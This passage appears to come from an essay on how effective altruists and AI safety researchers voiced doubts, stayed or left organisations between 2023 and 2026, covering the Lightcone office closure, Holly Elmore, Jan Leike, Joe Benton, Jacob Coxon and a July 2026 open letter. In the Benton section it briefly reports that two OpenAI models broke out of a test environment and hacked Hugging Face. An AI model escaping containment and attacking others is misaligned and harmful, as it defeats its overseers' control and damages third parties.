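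Habryka still believed that AI was extremely dangerous, but he had doubts about strategy. His list is useful evidence because he wrote it at the time and did not have to rely on memory, which proved unreliable in Rethink Priorities' surveys.

He also wrote in the list that he suspected some of his doubts came from feeling alienated as his social circle became more professional, and that people in this position often invent impressive reasons for preferring the old ways. Many alignment researchers had told him that they found it hard to think clearly in the community, and that they thought better once they got some distance from it or left Berkeley. He wasn't sure that their work had improved.

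Ben Pace, who ran the offices with Habryka, shared some of these concerns. He thought the movement was attracting careerists who mainly wanted "an interesting, well-paying job in a place with nice nerds". But he also had practical reasons for closing the offices. Lightcone was developing another site, and splitting his time between the two had serious drawbacks. He found a permanent office hard to experiment with and was disappointed that its users did not invest more in one another. He later said he had mainly wanted to use his time for something better, whereas Habryka wanted to step back and ask whether they were helping at all.

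Before the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of three organisations based in the offices and 13 other users. The conversations left him more hopeful about building something similar in future. So two people who made the same exit on the same day had partly different reasons for it and felt differently about what came next, and counting the closure as a single case of disillusionment would hide those differences.

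Nothing in the messages shows that Habryka or Pace stayed on because leaving felt disloyal. Habryka had written down his doubts three months before the closure was announced, and had held some of them for longer. But Pace said that for about the last six months they had expected to do something quite different afterwards, and he thought the offices were still worth running in the meantime, which is a judgement about costs and benefits.

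The closure was also a form of voice, because Habryka and Pace explained themselves to the people they were leaving, invited them to argue in a dedicated channel, and then published their criticisms. Habryka thought it quite likely that he would return to building the community with new conviction. In that respect the closure resembled a boycott, which Hirschman placed between exit and voice, but Habryka set no conditions for coming back.

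He left only part of what he had built. He kept LessWrong running, and Lightcone turned its other Berkeley site into Lighthaven, a venue for conferences and other programmes. When a reader later asked how this differed from the offices, the team replied that Lighthaven charges for most things, attracts people from other communities, and has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, whereas the offices had more than 100 regular users. They still thought shared spaces were valuable, but regretted the community they had first invested in.

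Habryka could also act on his doubts more easily than most people. He ran the organisation, and Pace expected that Open Philanthropy would have kept paying for the offices, so a shortage of money did not force the closure. The Berkeley researcher can't shut down the project she doubts. If she took a similar list to her manager, she might be moved to another project, or her contract might not be renewed.

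Both *Doing EA Better* and the Lightcone messages suggest that the collapse led people to voice doubts they already held. These two sources may not be typical, because people had good reason to publish earlier worries that seemed to have come true, but not worries that had faded or were about quite different problems.

### The label after 2023

Later essays about leaving often focused more on the movement's direction than on FTX. In *Why I’m leaving*, an anonymous writer described having felt part of the community for years without being very active in it. They disliked its growing interest in speculative ways to influence the distant future, and planned to keep donating and supporting concrete projects, but not under the name of effective altruism. Someone who organises EA groups replied that they often heard similar things. The organiser asked whether members would "silently abide" whatever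 the movement became or would have to leave, and added that many were already leaving. *I am sad* complained that the label now belonged to people who expect human-level AI soon.

One critic followed Hirschman's sequence fairly closely. She wrote long posts accusing effective altruists of caring too little about the truth, then announced on Facebook that she had quit. About five months later she released a podcast episode in which she and a friend each tried to change the other's mind. The friend eventually agreed that she was right to leave, but he wanted to put more effort into fixing the movement.

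People also dropped the label without writing about it, and many began to call themselves "EA adjacent". In 2025 Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told Wired she did not identify with effective altruism and thought it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that it was "not a theme of the organization".

Many effective altruists found this hard to accept. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and had joined Anthropic that January. Askell and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, were among the first 70 people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Three of the movement's largest funders, including Bankman-Fried, had invested early in Anthropic. Critics accepted that people could stop identifying with a movement, but thought it dishonest to play down such close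 ties.

An Anthropic employee who still identified as an effective altruist replied that the quotations were misleading, and that journalists can make almost anyone look bad by choosing a few remarks. The employee thought the company was far closer to EA than almost any other large firm, but much less close than the movement's own organisations. The employee also pointed out that some of Anthropic's strongest opponents were effective altruists, which would give its leaders a reason to distance themselves from the movement even if FTX had never existed.

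The label people use is therefore a poor measure of their attachment to the movement. One person became "EA adjacent" before the collapse, after taking concerns about a prominent writer to several leading members and finding their answers weak. This person still shared many of the movement's values and worked on its causes. They were more likely to admit the connection when outsiders mocked the movement, because they thought the mockery usually missed the real problems.

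Some effective altruists worried that people were protecting themselves in ways that hurt one another. If everyone who can easily drop the name does so, those who keep it look more suspicious. The state school in Hirschman's example has a similar problem when its most demanding parents leave. A person could keep calling herself an effective altruist mainly to make life easier for the others. This would be loyalty in quite a strict sense, since she would accept some disadvantage to help the group.

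By late 2026, effective altruism was regaining money faster than it was regaining its reputation. Anthropic went public that November. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company had pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders had said they would give away 80% of their equity. In August, *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) had described the movement as still recovering from FTX. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) argued that some of the company's newly rich staff were open effective altruists while others were "hiding in plain sight".

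The effective altruist label still had disadvantages, some of them now political. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported in September that the Trump administration was attacking the movement for promoting fears of AI "doom". FTX also still caused controversy. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) describes an uproar when Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, hired Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and had been convicted of fraud. An AI safety researcher who wants to work in government could sensibly avoid the label, whatever she feels about the community.

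### Why FTX is a poor test of loyalty

The scandal took away grants and jobs as well as changing what people thought of the movement, so researchers could not simply compare how quickly more and less attached members left. Suppose two members rate the movement at 8 out of 10 before the collapse. Each has an alternative worth 7, or 6 after subtracting a point for the burden of leaving. Only one of them is loyal to the movement, and that loyalty is worth 2 points.

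The scandal lowers both ratings to 5. The member without loyalty leaves because 5 is less than 6, while the loyal member stays because loyalty adds 2, bringing her total to 7. If the loyal member also loses a grant, and this makes staying worth 2 points less, her total falls to 5 and she leaves too. An outsider who saw both people quit in the same month might conclude that loyalty had made no difference.

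The damage to the movement's reputation is harder to allow for, because it could have pushed people in either direction. It gave members a reason to drop the name, as many survey respondents did, but it could also have made other employers wary of them, which would make leaving harder. There were other scandals too. In January 2023 an old email resurfaced in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used a racial slur, so a person who left that spring may have been reacting to the email.

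A fairer test would compare people who had depended on FTX's money with people who had other funders but were equally attached to the movement and equally upset. Both groups suffered from the movement's damaged reputation, but only the first lost its grants. The comparison would still be imperfect, because more projects had to compete for the remaining donors' money after FTX collapsed. People with other funders therefore also had reason to worry about their next grant, and perhaps to keep their criticisms to themselves.

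The money from Anthropic could provide another comparison. If it reaches AI safety while the movement's name is still unpopular, people who left for lack of funding should be more willing to return than those who left because they no longer trusted the leaders. But four years have passed since the collapse, and many of them will have built careers and friendships elsewhere that they would have to give up to return.

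## AI safety workers who protested, stayed or left, 2023 to 2026

Holly Elmore was an organiser in effective altruism for a decade, first at Harvard, and later worked at Rethink Priorities. She stayed in the movement "for a long time" to argue for an older version of it. She quit her job to campaign for a pause in AI development, and eventually also gave up what she called the comforts of a community she loved.

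Elmore came to doubt the strategy of working with AI companies, though she never doubted that AI was dangerous. She now thinks technical safety work will achieve little until governments force a halt. She says that in 2023 Open Philanthropy refused to consider funding work on a pause, and that many effective altruists followed its lead.

In early 2024, a protest organiser from PauseAI US still called herself an effective altruist. She had just led a protest at OpenAI, and a fellow protester accused her of misleading people because her press release had confused the company's charter with its usage policy, a mistake she had already corrected. He wanted the community to have some way to restrain prominent members who act alone. She replied that PauseAI US did not need the movement's approval.

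She later decided she had been a hypocrite. She had told people they were deluded to think they could change AI companies from within, while she was still trying to change effective altruism from within. She announced she would not be friends with anyone who worked for an AI company or go to parties where she had to be nice to them. They could still contact her if they had something to leak or needed help leaving.

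Elmore says she had a lot of influence in the movement, which may have made her more willing to stay and argue. She resigned from her job despite her attachment to the movement. Afterwards she lost much of her social circle, which she described as an extended family that had made her choose between it and doing the right thing.

Elmore's ultimatum also suggests that, in a community that disagrees about AI companies, friendships can make it harder to stay at one as well as harder to leave. A safety researcher at an AI company who was friends with her would lose that friendship by staying.

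### Whether Elmore misjudged her allies

Many of the effective altruists who replied to Elmore shared her worries. One had given $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of her earlier posts, and thought she was unwise to write off people like them. Another cited a survey of users of the movement's forum, in which 13% thought nobody should ever build human-level AI, 26% wanted some form of immediate pause, and 21% wanted a pause if AI crossed a particular threshold. Only 5% wanted to speed up development, even in a safe American company.

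Elmore's defenders said these figures were irrelevant to her criticism. They thought her real targets were people who expect AI companies to endanger everyone but stay on friendly terms with the companies or take a salary from them. The survey had no questions about that. Elmore also distinguished the forum's users from the core community in the Bay Area, which she considered more influential and much less sympathetic.

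One commenter who did not fully agree with her thought that social conformity and fear of social risk were the main reasons more people did not openly oppose working at AI companies. The commenter also thought that most members feel unable to judge whether anyone can improve a company from inside, so they defer to people who think it is possible. This supports the idea that ties to the community keep people quiet, but it is one person's impression of what others think.

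Another reply suggested a simpler explanation, that people may just disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how much safety work they can do inside a company, and whether a campaign for a pause would succeed. Elmore answered that people who try to change the industry from within soon adopt its outlook and rationalise together. Both accounts could be true of different people, and it would be hard to tell from someone's forum posts which one applies to them.

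She misread some individuals. When one commenter criticised her tone, she accused him of threatening to stop caring about the problem. Someone else pointed out that the commenter had worked with a member of her team on a project supporting grassroots pressure on Congress, and was the sort of person she might want to hire. Since a campaigner can mistake a supporter for an opponent in a public argument, outsiders should be cautious about guessing why someone they barely know has stayed in a job.

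A former OpenAI employee was more sympathetic, having struggled to find the courage to speak up while at the company, where it was cool to race ahead and uncool to say that this might well kill everyone. They thought peer pressure, money and status influence even people who feel unaffected. But the peer pressure they described came from colleagues at an AI company, and someone with close friends in AI safety might have found it easier to resist.

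### Leaving an employer but staying in the field

Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment until May 2024, then joined Anthropic. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as writing that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". He disagreed well before he left, but it is unclear from his statement how much of the delay came from attachment. The head of a team has a good chance of being heard, and may stay simply to see whether the leaders change their minds.

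Mrinank Sharma's resignation in February 2026 is even harder to interpret. Landymore reported that Sharma had been at Anthropic since 2023 and had led its safeguards research team since the company formed it early in 2025. He shared a letter with colleagues that warned of a world "in peril" but gave few specifics. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long he had doubts before he resigned.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August 2026. He had planned to write about his reasons at some point, but Coxon's resignation in September prompted him to do so immediately. Benton argued that competition pushes every leading AI company to underinvest in safety. OpenAI had disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Benton thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as serious.

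He did not reject his former colleagues' work or question their sincerity. He wrote that many of them were terrified of the systems they were building. His main complaint was that nobody outside the companies can see what happens inside them. An AI company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and he doubted that governments would find the will to restrain development while outsiders could not see inside. Joining METR let him try to show that independent checks are possible.

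METR recruits from the same network as many other safety organisations, so Benton may have been able to change jobs without losing many friends, and close professional ties could have made the move easier. But Benton does not mention effective altruism in his essay, or say when his doubts began or what had kept him at Anthropic, so we can't tell from it whether loyalty delayed his departure.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

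Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after about three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from a very large dataset. This work makes models more capable, so he was not in an AI safety role. He had become more worried about AI, and he did not resign out of lost faith in the need for safety work.

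In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), a TIME interview reprinted by The Bhutanese, he said he left after concluding that progress was speeding up and that the companies did not have it under control, not because of any single breakthrough. He regretted his part in it, but said the world had looked very different three years earlier and that it takes time "to fully internalize emotionally" that everything might go wrong. This suggests that, besides attachment and switching costs, people may delay leaving because they can accept an argument for years before it affects what they do.

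Money did not keep him at Anthropic for long. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he had been there for four months, and employees receive their first equity after six. Someone who had decided to leave and cared mainly about money would have waited another two months, though he still owned equity in OpenAI and so was not giving up everything he had earned from AI.

This is unusually clear evidence about a switching cost, because the date when leaving would become cheaper was known in advance. It is weaker evidence about loyalty to Anthropic, since four months is not long to grow attached to an employer. People who leave soon after receiving their equity are harder to judge, because they might have stayed for the money or because they were still making up their minds.

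Coxon discussed his decision with many colleagues before he left, and found broad agreement that the industry's course was risky. Two months earlier he had signed an open letter about the pace of AI development. He said that staff at Anthropic debated the dangers openly, while those at OpenAI were more guarded, partly because leaks made candid discussion difficult. If he is right, some of the silence at OpenAI had little to do with people's attachment to the company.

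According to CTech, Coxon said Anthropic's staff continue because they believe "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify continuing. Their belief resembles the favourable view of their own group that kept the students in Van Vugt and Hart's research from wanting to leave. But a favourable view can be accurate, and Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors.

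The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that the researcher was leaving the industry altogether. In the TIME interview, he said he hoped to help people understand what the future might look like, as the AI Futures Project does with its forecasts. He would then be leaving AI companies but becoming more involved in work on the danger from AI.

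Coxon's former colleagues mostly supported him, at least in public. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that two senior safety researchers at Anthropic endorsed his warning and that Benton called his account "broadly accurate". Much of the ridicule came from outside, including from a technology journalist who called the post sanctimonious. In Van Vugt and Chang's experiments, students distrusted members who left their group to make more money, but Coxon gave up money, and many of his colleagues already shared his fears. Anyone at Anthropic who felt betrayed also had good reason not to say so while the post was attracting sympathy around the world.

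### Those who spoke and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was one of the researchers who supported Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reported that he believed the company was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligent system and was not clearly on track to find one.

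Hubinger had managed Benton, and they worked on the same problems. Both thought that AI might destroy humanity, but only Benton left. So thinking the risk is high is not enough by itself to decide whether someone should work at an AI company. Hubinger's statement is consistent with loyalty, but also with a belief that his work is most useful where he is. He may not be a doubter, because someone can think a problem is unsolved without thinking that their employer has the wrong strategy for solving it.

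Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Senior staff generally have more influence and more equity, and have had longer to grow attached to the company, any of which could keep a worried person there. His observation shows that concern and long service can go together in an AI company, but not which of these reasons leads people to stay.

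In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, announced that he was moving to Anthropic, although he wrote that the technology such companies are building has a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore called him a sellout. Carlsmith continued to speak publicly after he joined, and in March 2026 he published an essay about restraining AI development for safety. He was already worried about the technology when he took the job, so loyalty to the company cannot have first persuaded him that working there was acceptable.

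The largest protest was an open letter in July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but it did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause but were concerned about how the technology was advancing (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

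*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list with 1,134 signatories on 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Hubinger, Marks, Carlsmith, Leike, Coxon and Neel Nanda all signed. Nanda had made a point of still identifying as an effective altruist the year before. Later the same day, according to a count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

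Many of these people took little risk by signing, because Anthropic's chief executive also signed the letter and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The wording also let people sign without accepting any particular estimate of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the wording was too soft, and said that if experts disagreed as sharply about the safety of a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. In reply, thezvi said the letter had to be vague to get so many signatures.

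Even so, 267 of the signatories, about 24%, withheld their names. Some may have signed before they knew that their employer approved, and others may dislike publicity. But if nearly a quarter preferred to be anonymous on a letter this mild, far fewer people would probably sign their names to a criticism of a particular company's strategy.

Seventy people added public comments, and some went much further than the letter. Swante Scholz, who works at Google, worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. An operations manager at Anthropic described the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans as "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Both commented under their own names while employed by the companies, so people with serious worries can evidently criticize their employers publicly without resigning.

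The letter may also make it easier for others to speak. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed it partly to help create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. A Google engineer hoped that people in different companies and countries would realise that the others also wanted to slow down. Berg and colleagues had found that alignment researchers misjudged one another's views, and a public list of names could correct some of these mistakes. The list would be less help to someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated, because she would see that more than a thousand colleagues disagree with her.

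### The case for staying and Bengio's appeal

People who stay often point first to the race between companies. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beneath the letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", so everyone must slow down together. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks similarly attributed companies' behaviour to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A researcher who leaves certainly can't stop the race if a whole company can't stop it by withdrawing.

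One argument for staying is that somebody has to do the safety work. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that safety teams must "sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months". Zachary Kenton, who works at Google on ways to supervise AI systems, called oversight "a tractable problem" that needs more research and time. On this view, when a safety researcher resigns, AI development continues at the same speed with one fewer person working on safety.

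This argument is strong for an individual, because one resignation would hardly affect Anthropic. It is weaker for a large group, because the company would have trouble replacing the tenth of its staff who signed the letter if they all left at once. The argument also depends on safety work making the company's products safer without helping it build more dangerous ones sooner.

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. He said he was not judging those who stay, but argued that companies' safety efforts sometimes conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He asked researchers to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be part of the effort.

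He also described avoiding that question himself. For a long time he played down the arguments of colleagues who thought they were building something unsafe, because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he could no longer reconcile these beliefs with what he saw, and decided to devote himself to reducing the danger.

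Bengio blames his love of the work rather than loyalty to a group. His account resembles the explanation based on past investment. That explanation fit Van Vugt and Hart's students poorly, but they had invested only a few minutes in a game, compared with Bengio's decades in deep learning.

Safety staff at AI companies may reason in the same way, but his experience can't show that they do. He was explaining why he had once dismissed the danger, and most of his readers already take it seriously. He also has an interest in persuading them. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safe AI, and told readers that it needed people like them. But the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, so he could make leaving easier for some of them by offering a funded alternative.

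### What the cases have in common

The table compares five people who wanted AI companies to be more careful. It includes only what they or their public records make clear.

| Person | Main concern | Known timing | Voice | Where they went | What they say kept people in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elmore | Effective altruists are too close to AI companies | A decade in the movement, and a long time arguing for change | Before and after leaving | PauseAI US | Hope of changing a community she loved |
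| Leike | OpenAI's priorities | Disagreed "for quite some time" | Before and after leaving | Anthropic | Does not say |
| Benton | Too little safety work and outside scrutiny | Start of doubts unknown | Public explanation after leaving | METR | For colleagues, fear of less careful replacements |
| Coxon | The race to build superintelligence | Three years in the industry, four months at Anthropic | Talked to colleagues and signed the letter | Out of the industry | For himself, slowness to feel the danger; for colleagues, fatalism |
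| Hubinger | No plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Almost a decade working on such problems | Public while employed | Stayed at Anthropic | Believes the company is trying its best |

Only Elmore gives attachment to a community as a reason for staying, and she was slow to leave a movement, not an employer. Neither Benton's essay nor Coxon's interviews mention friends, housing or effective altruism as a reason they delayed leaving. People may leave out such reasons because they sound less respectable than arguments about strategy. But a researcher who assumed this of everyone who didn't mention loyalty would repeat the mistake that Barry criticised.

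None of the five gives a date for when their doubts began, so it is impossible to calculate how long any of them delayed. The cases fit the earlier prediction that people who doubt the strategy will speak up and then move elsewhere in the field. People who did this were also much more likely to become famous.

### Doubters who think the risk is overstated

Public examples of the Berkeley researcher's kind of doubt are far rarer. In January 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere published an essay explaining why he felt uneasy about very high estimates of the risk from AI. He suspected that people had put more effort into finding and spreading arguments for the danger than arguments against it, and he distrusted long chains of reasoning that rely on imprecise concepts. He disputed the size of the risk but still considered it important, so his case doesn't show what happens when someone in AI safety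 stops believing in it.

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who had all worked at Epoch, founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work throughout the economy. They were more optimistic about rapid automation than most people in AI safety. Some people in the field criticised them publicly, partly because donors worried about AI had helped to fund Epoch.

This was a colder reception than Coxon got, as one would expect from the experiments with Israelis for people who move towards the other side. But the critics also thought that Mechanize would do harm by speeding up AI. They would not have objected in this way to a sceptic who left to work on malaria, so the episode is a poor guide to how the Berkeley researcher's friends would treat her.

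Milder scepticism about the risk seems acceptable inside AI companies. In comments on the July letter, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic said he did not think the current pace of development was dangerous yet, and a data scientist at Meta thought the most likely outcomes were good. Both signed anyway because they wanted the option of slowing down. They could disagree with more frightened colleagues about the risk and still support their request.

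A safety researcher at a large company who stops believing in the danger may also find it easy to leave safety work. Coxon said that many people at OpenAI were there for the money or had not thought much about the stakes. A safety researcher there could move to a product team and keep her employer, her salary and perhaps most of her friends. Nobody outside the company would notice the move. The Berkeley researcher works for a nonprofit that exists only to reduce the risk, so she would have to resign.

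People who think AI may kill everybody have an urgent warning to give when they resign, and newspapers will print it. People who resign after concluding that the danger is small have less reason to announce it, and they can avoid insulting their friends by not explaining why they left. The shortage of public examples is therefore weak evidence that such people are rare.

### Why public exits are misleading evidence

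Even among people who resign with a warning, the public hears about only a few. Lichtenberg reported that Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. He thought timing was part of the reason, because the public had turned against data centres by the time Coxon resigned. A post can also spread largely because many people are already sharing it. The attention a resignation gets is therefore a poor guide to how typical it is.

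People who leave quietly or stay silent go unnoticed, which can distort the apparent effect of loyalty. Suppose 50 doubters are strongly attached to the community and 50 are weakly attached, and that over three years 10 of the strongly attached and 20 of the weakly attached leave. Strong attachment then halves the rate of leaving.

Now suppose that half of the strongly attached leavers explain themselves in public, because they still care about the group, while only a tenth of the weakly attached ones do. Newspaper readers would learn of five strongly attached leavers and two weakly attached ones. They might conclude that attachment makes people more likely to resign, when it actually makes them less likely to. If the strongly attached leavers all kept quiet to protect their friendships, readers would hear only of the two weakly attached ones, and the effect of loyalty would look stronger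 than it is.

The record also leaves out the longest delays. Someone who began to doubt in 2024 and will resign in 2030 is not yet on any list of exits. Anyone who began to doubt that year and had left by the end of 2026 waited less than three years. Averaging only the people who have already left would therefore underestimate the delay, and the error would be largest if loyalty made some people wait for a very long time.

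Comparing an organisation's staff lists from year to year would identify people who left without making a statement, so that exit interviews could include them too.
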